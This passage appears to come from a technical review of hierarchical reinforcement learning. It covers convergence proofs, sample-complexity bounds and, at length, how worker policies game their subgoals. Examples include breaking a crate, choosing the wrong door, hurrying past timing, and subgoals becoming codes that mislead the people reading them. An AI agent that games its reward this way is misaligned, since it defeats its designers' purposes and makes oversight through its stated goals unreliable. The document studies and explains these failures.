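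HTB also did not always need its single-step update. On Reacher-v1, a version with neither this update nor relabelling reached 95.4%, almost the same as the full method. On a maze with sparse rewards, the simpler version did better, at 35.0% against 19.4%, although the results varied widely between runs. Liu and Jing suggest that sparse mazes may need a better way to choose which goals to update. Their proof treats the manager and the worker as fixed during an update, and they leave open whether the system converges when both are learning.

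## What has been proved when both layers learn at once

Liu and Jing's proof assumes that the manager and the worker are fixed during each update, so it doesn't show whether two layers that keep adapting to each other converge. Relabelling corrects old records but doesn't guarantee convergence either. A few papers prove results about joint learning, mostly for problems small enough to store every value estimate in a table.

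These papers treat the layers as two linked decision problems. In the manager's problem, an action is a subgoal, the next state is the state the worker has reached when the interval ends, and the reward is the task reward collected during the interval. In the worker's problem, the state includes the current subgoal, and the reward is the intrinsic reward.

Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2023), in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies*, give the example of an ant in a small maze where the wind blows in a random direction at each step. The ant can stand still or move with the wind, and the manager tells it to go north, south, east or west. The best way to go west is to stand still until the wind blows west, but an untrained ant drifts about. The manager's transition probabilities and expected rewards therefore change as the ant learns. The worker's problem can also change if its value estimates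 extend beyond the end of the interval, because they then depend on which subgoal the manager will set next.

### When only the manager depends on the worker

Carvalho and colleagues remove the second dependence. In their model, the worker's learning problem ends when the interval does, so the manager's next choice doesn't affect it. The interval has a random length, with this probability of lasting t steps:

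P(t) = (1 − γ)γᵗ, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The mean interval length is γ/(1 − γ), or 9 steps when γ = 0.9. About 11% of intervals would then last more than 20 steps.

Under this rule, the interval's length follows a geometric distribution: the interval is equally likely to end at every step, so the worker doesn't need to track how much time has passed. The chance that the interval ends before a reward arrives reduces the reward's expected value just as discounting by γ would. The worker therefore faces an ordinary discounted problem for each subgoal.

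Fixed intervals don't fit this model because its state leaves out the time remaining, and the worker's best action may depend on that time. For example, a worker two squares from its target can reach it with five steps left but not with one. Carvalho and colleagues say their results should still hold for a fixed number of steps followed by a short random extension, but they don't prove it.

They also write that a larger γ gives shorter intervals, but their formula gives longer ones. The slip seems to affect the discount they suggest for the manager, γ^(1/γ), which is about 0.89 when γ = 0.9. Over nine steps, the discount would be 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Their theorems don't depend on this suggestion.

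By their first theorem, if the worker's policy converges, the manager's transition probabilities, rewards and values converge too. Suppose a worker has a chance p of reaching its target at each step and stays there once it arrives. With geometric intervals, the chance that it is at the target when the interval ends is γp/(1 − γ + γp). With γ = 0.9, this is 0.47 for p = 0.1, 0.73 for p = 0.3 and 0.82 for p = 0.5. As training raises p toward 0.5, the manager's probability of a transition to the target therefore converges to 0.82. The proof shows that the manager's whole transition table varies smoothly with the worker's policy.

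The second theorem states that Q-learning for the manager then converges with probability 1 if the manager keeps trying every subgoal in every state and its step sizes shrink at a standard rate. Each update reduces the manager's error on average, apart from a leftover term caused by recent changes in the worker. That term shrinks to zero as the worker settles.

Carvalho and colleagues note that the result holds whatever policy the worker settles on, even a bad one, and that the manager then learns the correct values of its subgoals for that worker. They also extend the result to more levels by treating two settled layers as the worker for a third.

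### When each layer depends on the other

*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Massimiliano Manenti and Andrea Iannelli, covers fixed intervals and lets each layer's problem depend on the other's policy. They object that geometric intervals can be arbitrarily long and tie the worker's discount γ to the average length, so that an average of 40 steps would require a γ of about 0.976.

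Their algorithm, Feudal Q-learning, gives each layer its own copy of the Q-learning update:

Manager, every c steps: Qₘ(s, g) ← Qₘ(s, g) + β [ R + γᶜ max Qₘ(s′, g′) − Qₘ(s, g) ]

Worker, every step: Q_w(x, a) ← Q_w(x, a) + α [ r_w + γ_w max Q_w(x′, a′) − Q_w(x, a) ]

R is the discounted task reward from the interval, r_w is the worker's own reward, and γ and γ_w are the two discount factors. The worker's state x consists of the environment's state, the current subgoal and the number of steps since the manager's last decision, which the worker needs to track time within the interval. At the end of an interval, x′ contains the manager's new subgoal, so the worker's estimates depend on the manager's policy.

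The step sizes α and β have to shrink, but slowly enough that each layer can still correct any starting estimate. The ratio β/α also has to approach zero, so that the manager learns more and more slowly compared with the worker. In Manenti and Iannelli's experiments, the step sizes worked out roughly as follows:

| Update number | Worker's step size α | Manager's step size β | α divided by β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
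| 0 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 19 |
| 50,000 | 0.12 | 0.0040 | 31 |
| 500,000 | 0.031 | 0.00063 | 49 |

When step sizes are small, the noise in many updates largely cancels out, and the estimates follow a smooth path. Manenti and Iannelli describe this path with two differential equations, where x now stands for the worker's whole table of estimates and y for the manager's:

Fast: dx/dt = h(x, y), with y held fixed

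Slow: dy/dt = g(λ(y), y)

The functions h and g give each layer's average update. For any fixed manager y, the worker's estimates move toward λ(y), the estimates of a worker fully trained for that manager. The slow equation treats the worker as fully trained at every moment. Engineers make a similar approximation when they design an outer control loop as if the inner loop had already reached its setpoint.

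The theorem states that the estimates stay bounded and that both tables converge with probability 1 to values that satisfy both layers' Bellman equations. It assumes that the sets of states, actions and subgoals are finite, and that each layer learns from data produced by its current policy, since reusing old data would add a bias that doesn't vanish. HIRO and HAC learn from replay buffers in continuous state spaces, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

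The policies must also change smoothly with the estimates. This rules out the common method of usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, because the preferred action switches abruptly when one estimate overtakes another. Manenti and Iannelli instead use Boltzmann exploration, which gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value.

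### Two places to settle

The fast equation always leads to the same result because each round of averaged updates brings any two tables closer together. If they differ by at most 10 and γ_w = 0.9, they differ by at most 9 afterwards. Manenti and Iannelli say that "similar steps" prove the same for the slow equation. But that argument compares two tables under the same transitions and rewards, and in the slow equation, changing the manager's estimates changes the worker's behaviour, which changes the manager's transitions and rewards.

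A small example shows that this matters. Suppose a robot works in a room with a red button and a blue button. At each step in the room, it presses one button and then either stays or spends one step in the corridor before coming back. The task reward is 1 for pressing red and staying or for pressing blue and leaving, and 0 otherwise. The manager chooses the button. The worker earns 3 for pressing red when told to, 1 for pressing blue when told to, 0 for pressing the wrong button, and 2 for each step in the corridor.

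If the manager always chooses red, the worker can earn 3 per step in the room, so it stays. Always choosing red is then the manager's best policy, because a worker that presses blue and stays earns no task reward. If the manager always chooses blue, the worker can earn only 1 per step in the room, so it leaves for the corridor whenever it can. It would leave even if the manager chose red once, and pressing red and leaving earns no task reward, so always choosing blue is then the manager's best policy.

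Both arrangements satisfy both Bellman equations. The red one earns the task reward at every step, while the blue one earns it every other step. Which one the layers reach can depend on their starting estimates, so the theorem seems to need another condition to guarantee a single limit. The worker presses the correct button every time in both arrangements, so measuring compliance would not reveal that the hierarchy had reached the worse one.

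This trap depends on the worker anticipating the manager's future choices. Carvalho and colleagues' worker can't do that, because its problem ends with the interval. Director's worker estimates future reward as if its goal would never change, so its estimates also leave out the manager's next choice.

### Deciding rarely and learning slowly

A manager can be slow because it decides rarely (a large interval c) or because it learns slowly (a small step size β). The convergence theorem requires only slow learning. It covers a manager that sets a new subgoal at every step, as long as β/α approaches zero, but not one that decides every 1,000 steps and uses the same step size as its worker.

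The manager learns somewhat more slowly because it decides, and so updates, only once per interval. With c = 10 and equal step sizes, the worker makes ten updates for each of the manager's. That ratio stays at ten throughout training, but the proof requires it to grow without limit.

Jameson's manager was slow in both acting and learning, since it decided once every 40 steps and didn't start learning until he had frozen the lower controller. Training in phases like this is an extreme version of using a slow learning rate.

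A manager that learns slowly can still react quickly to surprises if it decides often (small c), but it takes longer to find out that a subgoal leads to poor results.

Manenti and Iannelli tested the effect of learning speed in a grid of rooms, where an agent that could turn or step forward had to reach a green tile. The manager chose a tile as the subgoal, and the worker earned reward for reaching it. They varied the manager's step size and kept the worker's settings fixed, over 5,000 episodes of 300 steps, with five runs for each setting. A larger step size made the system converge faster, but if it was too large, the system had trouble reaching the best policy. This fits the theory, but it also shows that a manager can learn too slowly for practical purposes.

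In the run Manenti and Iannelli describe in most detail, the system consistently earned a total reward of 49 per episode after about 886 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning eventually reached the same reward, but they plotted only the level it converged to, so the comparison doesn't show which method learned faster.

Adding some task reward to the worker's own reward also sped up convergence. The paper did not report how often the worker reached its subgoals, so the faster convergence doesn't show that the worker reached them more often.

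After the green tile was moved to another room, an agent trained with the tile in its original room learned the new task in about 6,816 episodes, 21% fewer than the 8,620 an untrained agent needed, and reached a higher reward. During retraining, the worker always took the action it valued most while the manager continued to explore, which suggests that the worker's skill at reaching tiles carried over. The 21% saving doesn't count the episodes spent on the first task, so pretraining saves episodes overall only if the agent needs both tasks or reuses the worker's skills several times.

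### The layers as players in a game

Manenti and Iannelli also describe the two layers as players in a game, each maximising its own value. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to the policy that gives it the best outcome, given that the other will respond with whatever is best for itself. Manenti and Iannelli conclude that Feudal Q-learning converges to a point that is both a Nash and a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the manager as the leader.

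The button example shows how Nash and Stackelberg equilibria can differ. If the layers settle on blue, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the manager committed to red, the worker would stay in the room and the manager's long-run reward would double, so blue is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. Manenti and Iannelli's proof that the two equilibria coincide assumes that there is only one solution and that the manager's best commitment is its best reply to the worker's response. The second assumption isn't true of games in general.

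A manager that reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium can still only choose among subgoals and can't change the worker's reward. Manenti and Iannelli call this reward "a free design parameter", and their theorem holds even if the reward is unrelated to the task.

Suppose the designer rewards the worker for standing still, whatever the subgoal. The worker learns to stand still, the choice of subgoal makes no difference, and the manager's estimates converge to the correct value of a robot that never moves. If the designer instead rewards the worker for moving away from the subgoal tile, the manager may learn to choose tiles behind the robot, and the hierarchy may do quite well. In both cases each layer is optimal in the theorem's sense, because the worker does the best it can for its own reward and the manager does the best it can with that worker. How the result compares with a good flat policy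 depends on the reward the designer chose.

### How much experience the layers need

A convergence theorem does not bound how long learning takes. Other papers address this through sample complexity, the number of episodes an algorithm needs for its policy to be within a margin ε of the best one with high probability.

Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derive a lower limit for two-level systems that learn both policies. Leaving out logarithms and a constant, it is the larger of these two quantities:

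Worker: (worker states × subgoals × actions × Hw²) / ε²

Manager: (manager states × subgoals × Hm²) / ε²

Hw is the largest number of steps in an interval, and Hm is the largest number of manager decisions in an episode. For a flat learner, the corresponding limit is (states × actions × H²)/ε², where H = Hw × Hm.

In a maze of 16 identical rooms with 25 squares each, suppose there are four actions and four possible exits as subgoals. If an interval lasts up to 20 steps and an episode has up to 10 intervals, the flat limit is 400 × 4 × 200², or 64 million, divided by ε². The worker's quantity is 25 × 4 × 4 × 20², or 160,000, and the manager's is 16 × 4 × 10², or 6,400. The larger of the two determines the hierarchical limit, which is therefore 400 times lower than the flat one. Much of the gain comes from the worker using what it learns in one room in all the others. Both quantities include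 the number of subgoals, so a small set helps both layers. As the maze grows, the manager's quantity eventually becomes larger than the worker's, and making the worker's problem easier no longer lowers the limit.

These figures show how much a hierarchy might save, but no one has shown that an algorithm can reach the lower bound. Robert and colleagues derive it from how hard each layer's problem is when the other layer's policy is fixed, so it leaves out any added difficulty of learning both at once. They also point out that even the best hierarchical policy can be worse than the best flat one, because the manager in their model can't interrupt the worker.

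Their own algorithm updates the manager only when the worker reaches its subgoal, much as Dayan and Hinton's managers learned only from obedient workers. This keeps early failures out of the manager's transition estimates, although the manager's rewards still change as the worker finds shorter routes. The algorithm was tested in mazes of up to 1,024 rooms, where a fifth of the moves went in a random direction. It had little advantage over ordinary Q-learning in mazes with 4 or 16 rooms, but a clear advantage in larger ones.

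A poor choice of subgoals can reverse the advantage. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies learning from a fixed set of recorded data, gives a formula in which the manager's data requirement grows with the number of subgoals and falls as 1/(1 − γⁿ)³, where n is the average interval. With γ = 0.99 and n = 10, the discount term is about 874 times smaller than for a flat learner. But if there are four actions and the manager needs a separate subgoal for every possible sequence of ten moves, it has 4¹⁰ subgoals, or about a million, compared with the flat learner's four actions. The manager then needs about 300 times as much data as the flat learner.

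In *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024) instead freeze one layer while the other learns, then swap, doubling the length of each phase. Each learner therefore faces a stationary problem within a phase. They bound the regret, the total reward lost during training compared with always following the best policies. The manager chooses among options whose starting and stopping rules are given but whose internal policies must be learned.

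Apart from logarithms, their bound over K episodes is:

C₁ H √(S O K d) + C₂ Hₒ √(O S A K Hₒ)

S, O and A are the numbers of states, options and actions, H is the episode length, d is the average number of options per episode, and Hₒ is the longest an option can last. For a flat learner, the bound is H√(S A K H). Suppose an episode has 400 steps and contains 40 options of 10 steps each, with four options and four actions. If C₁ and C₂ were both 1, the hierarchical bound would be about a third of the flat one. C₁ and C₂ reflect how differently the policies involved visit the states, and they can cancel this advantage, which here is gone once C₁ reaches about 3.1.

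Drappo and colleagues define the best pair of policies as the one that earns the most task reward, so both layers work toward the same objective. Their result therefore gives little information about a worker that maximises its own reward.

*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) lets each worker have its own reward. Its algorithm learns both layers in parallel by estimating the one-step transitions that all the workers share, then using them to calculate where a worker is likely to be at the end of its interval. When a worker's policy changes, the algorithm can recalculate the manager's transitions without collecting new data.

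When the aim is to reach a goal and each episode gives at most one unit of reward, the upper bound on the number of episodes the hierarchical algorithm needs is smaller than the bound for a comparable flat algorithm by a factor equal to the number of manager states, which is 16 in the maze above. This compares the guarantees for two particular algorithms, so it doesn't prove that every flat method needs 16 times as much experience.

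The guarantee depends on a link between the worker's reward and how the worker changes the state. Jonsson and colleagues point out that a worker can come arbitrarily close to the best value on its own reward while the hierarchy's value remains far from optimal. Their first condition rules this out by limiting how much the probabilities of the worker's final states can differ from the best worker's. Summed over all states, the difference can be at most twice the amount by which the worker's reward falls short of the best worker's.

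Suppose a worker earns 1 for leaving a room by the north exit and nothing for leaving by the south. If it goes north 90% of the time, it gives up 0.1 of reward. Its exit probabilities differ from an optimal worker's by 0.1 at each exit, or 0.2 in total, which is the most the condition allows. If leaving by the south exit instead earns 0.99, a worker that always goes south gives up only 0.01, but its probabilities differ by 2 in total, and the condition allows only 0.02. This worker is almost optimal for its own reward but takes the robot into the wrong room. The condition also has to hold for the task reward that the worker collects along the way, because two workers can leave by the same exit after doing very different things in the room.

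## How a worker can meet its subgoal and defeat its purpose

The worker leaves by the wrong exit because its own reward barely distinguishes the two exits. Other subgoals carry the same risk, because a subgoal specifies only a few features of the state that the manager wants, and the worker's reward measures only those features. A worker games its subgoal if it earns the intrinsic reward in a way that defeats the subgoal's purpose. The term doesn't imply intention, because the worker has no information about the purpose.

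### What the subgoal leaves out

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a crate of glassware. The manager first sends the robot to fetch a trolley from the far end of a corridor. The subgoal is a line on the floor 5 cells ahead, and the decision interval is 10 steps. After each step, the worker's reward is minus the number of cells left to the line, measured along the corridor. The crate is in front of the robot, which is strong enough to drive through it. Going around takes two sideways steps.

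| Route | Cells left after each of the 10 steps | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the crate | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −10 |
| Around the crate | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −20 |

The worker breaks the crate on its way to the line, although it could have spared the crate by taking another route. Both routes reach the line with time to spare, so a log of whether the worker met its subgoal would be the same for both. More training would only make the worker more likely to take the route that breaks the crate.

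The worker hurries because it is rewarded at every step. If the designer rewards it only for its position at step 10, both routes give a reward of 0, so its choice depends on accidents of training, such as which route it tried first. Even a tiny penalty for each movement would make it favor the crate route, which takes 5 moves while the detour takes 7.

Including the crate in the subgoal can change which route is better. Suppose the subgoal is "at the line, with the crate intact", and the worker loses an extra w at every step on which the crate is broken. The direct route breaks the crate on the first step, so its total is −10 − 10w. The detour's total is −20, so the detour is better if w is more than 1. With w = 2, for example, the direct route's total is −30. If the reward comes only at step 10, any positive w is enough to make the detour better.

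But the designer has to anticipate the crate, and the next corridor may contain a puddle or a person. Listing more variables also makes the manager's job harder, because it must pick a value for each one. Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, using a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to a point or pick up an object and place it. The subgoals were normally three coordinates, and a two-level agent converged after 10 rounds of training. When the experimenters added a fourth number that was always zero, the agent had still not converged after 100 rounds. A single-level agent learned as well with the extra number as without it.

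Dwiel and colleagues attribute the problem to the manager, which had to learn that only a small fraction of its possible subgoals was achievable. Hindsight actions and penalties for unreachable subgoals, the two remedies that HAC uses, were not enough to fix it. The number they added to the subgoal carried no useful information, whereas the state of the crate would, so the experiment shows only that a longer subgoal can hurt performance. There is also no single right set of variables to include in a subgoal. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) reports that the best subgoal features differed considerably from task to task in tests with a simulated humanoid.

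### The nearest door

The oldest clear example of this comes from MAXQ, a method in which a programmer splits a task into a tree of subtasks and the program learns a policy for each. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a robot that has to get from the left room of a small maze to a goal in the right room, with a penalty of 1 per move. The first subtask is to leave the left room, which has an upper door and a lower door. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door.

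Suppose the robot is 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower one. A worker penalized only for its own moves chooses the lower door, and the whole trip takes 8 moves. Going by the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6. The worker makes this mistake whenever the lower door is nearer by one, two or three moves.

Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy for a hierarchy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward that the given subtasks allow. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy only has to be the best for its own reward, given the policies below it. The robot that uses the nearest door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Dietterich aims for recursive optimality because a subtask whose policy doesn't depend on the task that called it can be learned once and reused elsewhere.

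In the maze, the worker would correctly choose the upper door if it also received −2 for leaving by that door and −6 for leaving by the lower one, because its totals would become −6 and −8. But those added rewards are the values of the doors for the rest of the task, which the designer doesn't know before solving it. Dietterich mentions an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses of these values and corrects them repeatedly. It converges to the hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the hierarchical problem again after each correction and doesn't always take less work than solving the flat problem.

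He also reports that it is easy to define subtasks that never complete the overall task. Suppose the robot can now move west as well, and the subtask for the right room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room. There its subtask is to leave, so it returns to the right room. It repeats this forever, completing every subtask without ever reaching the goal.

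### Arriving at the wrong time

Sometimes a subgoal leaves out the thing that matters because the robot can't control it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) gives the example of a robot returning a tennis ball. The manager can specify a position and speed for the racket, but specifying a position for the ball would make little sense, because the robot can't influence the ball until the racket hits it.

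Suppose the ball arrives at step 30, and the manager has found three subgoals that work: draw the racket back, lower it and swing. The half-trained worker reaches them in 12, 10 and 8 steps, so the swing meets the ball. The worker gets a reward of −1 for every step before it reaches a subgoal, so it learns to move faster. After more practice it needs only 7, 6 and 5 steps. This earns it more reward, but the manager's plan no longer works because the swing ends 12 steps before the ball arrives.

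Hindsight relabelling doesn't solve this. It changes the commanded racket position, but the record still shows the ball where it was when the worker finished. Records from a slow worker and a fast one therefore pair the same command with different ball positions. Gürtler and colleagues prove that relabelling makes the manager's data stationary if the subgoal covers the full state. Their counterexample of a robot trying to reach a moving platform shows why the result doesn't hold when the subgoal covers only the robot.

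HiTS adds a duration to each subgoal. The manager chooses a state and the number of steps after which the worker should be in it. The worker sees how many steps remain and earns a reward of 1 only if it is close enough to the state when the count reaches zero. Control then returns to the manager, whether or not the worker succeeded. A worker told to take 12, 10 and 8 steps now has to wait when it could go faster. The manager also receives a small penalty for each subgoal, which discourages it from issuing a new one at every step.

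They compared HiTS with HAC, whose worker tries to reach each subgoal as fast as possible, in three tasks that depend on timing:

| Task | HAC | HiTS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms: start a moving platform at the right moment to use it later | Levels off at about 40% success | About 86% success |
| Drawbridge: set a ship's sails in time to pass a bridge as it opens | Worse than a flat agent that sets the sails at once | Learns when to set them |
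| Tennis: return the ball to a target area | Returns a few balls, then declines after about 1.5 million steps | About 40% success within 20 million steps |

In some Platforms runs, HAC solved the task, but its solutions usually deteriorated soon afterwards. Gürtler and colleagues attribute this to the worker's improvement, as in the tennis example. The ship in Drawbridge can't brake, so a worker that always hurries can't wait, and the manager has no way to tell it to. The manager could slow the worker down by setting more subgoals close together, but it would then be making decisions more often, which the hierarchy was supposed to avoid.

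The experimenters also tested a version of HAC that included the time since the start of the episode in both its observations and its subgoals, but it did worse than ordinary HAC on Platforms. Once the worker had missed a deadline, it kept pursuing the expired subgoal until it ran out of allowed actions. HiTS results varied widely between runs on Platforms and Tennis, which Gürtler and colleagues attribute mainly to the tasks, where a small change in behaviour can have a large effect.

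A worker can also cause trouble by reaching its subgoal too fast. Suppose a robot that can brake at 2 m/s² has a subgoal half a metre from the edge of a platform. If it arrives at 0.5 m/s, it stops within about 6 cm. At 2 m/s, it needs a metre to stop and goes over the edge, even though it reached its subgoal and may have earned more reward for getting there sooner. For this reason, in HAC's pendulum task, a subgoal counts as met only if the pendulum is also moving slower than a set speed.

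A timed subgoal doesn't protect the crate, because the HiTS worker gets no reward before the deadline and so has no incentive to avoid breaking things on the way. The guarantee that HiTS gives the manager stationary data also assumes that the robot affects the rest of the world only when a subgoal falls due, so it doesn't cover a collision in the middle of an interval. The manager can learn to set a subgoal for the moment of contact, and in Tennis it used more subgoals around the time the racket hit the ball.

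### Goal spaces that merge different states

If the system learns its own goal space, no designer decides which variables to leave out. A network f maps each state to a short list of numbers, which is a point in the goal space. The manager picks a target point, and the worker gets reward for bringing f of its state close to it. If f maps two states to the same point, the worker gets the same reward for either. For example, f might map the two sides of a thin wall to almost the same point. If the manager then picks the point for the far side, the worker can get almost all of the reward by stopping on the near side.

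Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much such a goal space can cost. They compare the best hierarchy that uses it with one whose manager could call up any c-step behaviour directly. For every such behaviour, they look for the goal that makes the worker do something with nearly the same results. The mismatch after k steps is εₖ, which is 0 if the two distributions of states are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The number ε is an upper limit on the weighted average of the εₖ over the interval, and it has to hold for every starting state and every behaviour. Their theorem is:

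loss ≤ [ 2γ / (1 − γᶜ) ] · R · W · ε

Here the loss is measured in the starting state where it is greatest, R is the largest reward in absolute terms, and W is the sum of the discounted weights. Before discounting, each step has weight 1, except the last, which has weight 1/(1 − γ) because everything after the interval depends on where the worker ends up. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, W is 100, and the last step contributes about 91 of it.

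Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can be worth more than 100. The loss is then at most about 2,071ε. To guarantee a loss of 10 or less, ε has to be below about 0.005. At 0.05, the bound exceeds 100, so it gives no useful guarantee. A single wall that the goal space can't represent is enough to make ε this large. If the closest available goal always leaves the worker on the wrong side, the mismatch at the last step is 1 and ε is at least 0.91.

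The bound is a worst case, so a hierarchy can do well with a much larger ε. It counts every difference between outcomes, even ones that don't affect the task, such as which way a robot faces when it stops. It also assumes that the worker has found the best policy for its reward, so any loss from an imperfect worker policy adds to the bound.

Nachum and colleagues turned the theorem into a training objective, in which f learns to predict which states will follow from a sequence of actions. They tested it on ant tasks, learning f and both policies at the same time. In every task, theirs was the only learned goal space that performed nearly as well as the ant's true coordinates, even when the agent received a small overhead image instead of the coordinates. The comparison methods, including one that trained f on the task reward, mostly made no progress.

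In a task where an ant had to push a small block through a corridor, changing the block's recorded position moved the goal representation much more than changing the ant's. The worker is therefore judged mainly on where the block goes, and much less on where the ant ends up. That suits the task, since the reward depends mainly on the block. By the same reasoning, a representation trained this way would probably reflect whether a crate is broken, as long as the robot's observations show the crate and the goal space has enough capacity to represent it.

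Merging may be more likely in places the robot has rarely visited. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single fixed mapping may fit poorly where data is scarce, and proposes learning a range of possible mappings instead. If so, the areas the manager is trying to explore are also where the worker can most easily meet a subgoal in an unintended way.

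### When another reward outweighs the subgoal

A designer might try to protect the crate by giving the worker some task reward as well, as FeUdal Networks does. If an intact crate brings a task reward of 30, going around becomes better for the worker once its share of that reward is more than a third. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), which trains conversation programs, gives both layers task reward because, it argues, a worker rewarded only for its subgoals disregards its effect on the task.

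The same reward lets the worker override the manager. Suppose the worker receives all the task reward it collects, its value estimates exclude anything after the current interval, and a side room next to the robot's starting point contains parcels worth 45. Collecting them keeps the robot 5 cells from the line for all 10 steps, so the worker's total reward is −50 + 45 = −5, which is higher than −10. But the manager's subgoal was meant to get the robot to the trolley in time for a delivery worth 100, twenty steps later. The worker collects the parcels and misses the delivery, which its estimates don't include.

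Other extra rewards can also compete with the subgoal. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar states helps a worker discover how to reach difficult subgoals, but *MENTOR* (2024) warns that the bonus might also lead the worker to neglect them. MENTOR therefore trains two worker policies on the same stored experience, an exploratory policy and a base policy.

### Subgoals as codes

So far, the manager's subgoals have been states that the worker should reach. A learned manager may also issue subgoals that the worker need not reach. It learns which commands lead to high task reward, whether or not the worker achieves the states they name.

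Suppose a worker always covers 60% of the distance it is told to go. A manager that needs the robot 3 cells ahead will learn to command 5. A manager that can choose points in two dimensions may learn to get the robot around the crate by choosing a point inside the side wall. The worker can't reach that point, but it moves out of the crate's way as it tries. Hafner and colleagues found a milder case in a real system, Director. In a walking task, its goals showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. The robot can't hold that pose, but chasing it makes the robot walk.

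Nachum and colleagues build this reading into their theory by treating a goal as "an identifier to a low-level behavior" for the manager to activate, rather than as a state to reach. The manager then needs only a command for each useful behaviour, and it can still use a clumsy worker if it has learned what that worker does.

The drawback is that the manager has to relearn its code when the worker changes. If the worker that covers 60% of the distance improves to 100%, the command of 5 takes the robot 2 cells too far. HAC discourages such codes by penalising the manager whenever it tests a subgoal of 5 and the worker moves only 3, even if the outcome is good.

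Codes also make a hierarchy harder to supervise. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchical learning could help people check that an AI system does what they intended, since a person can follow and correct subgoals such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" but can hardly do so with forces on joints. That works only if the worker heads for the stairs when the manager sets that subgoal. If "reach the stairs" has come to mean "go fast past the kitchen", a person reading the subgoals would approve a plan that the robot isn't following.

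### Will the manager learn to avoid these goals?

A defender of learned hierarchies could argue that most of these problems correct themselves, because the manager trains on the true task reward and will stop choosing subgoals that ruin the delivery.

There is some evidence for this. HIRO, an earlier system by Nachum and colleagues, used subgoals in the Push task that left out the movable block, just as the corridor subgoal leaves out the crate. HIRO still succeeded in most episodes, so its manager must have learned to direct the ant around the block.

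But the ant's manager could choose points to either side, while the manager in the corridor can only set how far along the robot should go. Every command that takes the robot past the crate breaks it. The manager can learn to leave the trolley where it is, which keeps the glassware intact but means the delivery isn't made.

The manager's reward also has to reflect the damage. If the warehouse pays for each crate delivered without inspecting the contents, a broken crate earns the same as an intact one. The value of the subgoal then doesn't fall, so the manager doesn't learn to change it. Even when the reward does reflect the damage, the manager learns from it only after the worker has broken crates.

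The tennis result adds a difficulty that better task rewards wouldn't remove. HAC's manager trained on the true reward, but its performance still declined because the worker kept changing faster than the manager could adjust. Training on the true reward corrects the manager's estimates only for the worker's behavior so far.

Making the manager prefer reliable subgoals doesn't help much either. *S3* rewards the manager for subgoals whose outcome is easy to predict. For example, if it is hard to predict whether the worker will get through a narrow doorway, the manager favours a nearby hallway junction. With five runs per method, the system learned the ant tasks better than HIRO. But a worker that breaks the crate every time is predictable, so a bonus for predictability would not discourage this subgoal and might even favour it.

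The reply also doesn't apply when a person or a fixed plan sets the subgoals. If a programmer's subtask sends the robot through the wrong door, no value estimate falls, so the programmer has to notice the problem and rewrite the subtask. Dietterich advises giving every acceptable ending of a subtask a reward of 0 and every other ending a large penalty, such as −100. This worked well on the problems he tested, but the programmer still has to know which endings are acceptable.

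### Gaming, incompetence and goal misgeneralisation

A hierarchy can break the crate for other reasons, and the remedies differ. In incompetence, the worker fails to do what it is rewarded for. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward was right during training, but the worker learned to pursue something that was only correlated with it, and still competently pursues it in a new situation. The table uses the corridor example again. In the last two rows, the subgoal includes the crate, and a broken crate carries a penalty of 2 per step.

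| Failure | What the worker does | Its own reward | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming | The subgoal names only the line, so it drives through the crate | −10, the most it can earn | Change the subgoal or the reward |
| Incompetence | It tries to go around and clips the crate | Below −20 | More practice or an easier subgoal |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Every training corridor had a gap on the right, so it keeps right and hits a crate that leaves a gap only on the left | Below −20 | More varied training corridors |

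Only gaming earns the worker a high reward, so the reward distinguishes it from the other failures. More training on the same reward tends to worsen gaming but reduce incompetence. Goal misgeneralisation can be the hardest to catch, because the worker behaves correctly in every corridor it trained in. It could also affect how the worker interprets subgoals. If every subgoal in training led toward the exit, the worker might have learned to walk to the exit and ignore the subgoal.

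Many reported failures of hierarchies are cases of incompetence, in which no worker earns a high reward for doing the wrong thing. The agent with the useless fourth number failed because its manager couldn't find achievable commands. The managers that Levy and colleagues trained without subgoal tests had the same problem. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a well-trained planner and a well-trained controller that fail together because the planner's subgoals, though sensible for the task, are beyond the controller's ability.

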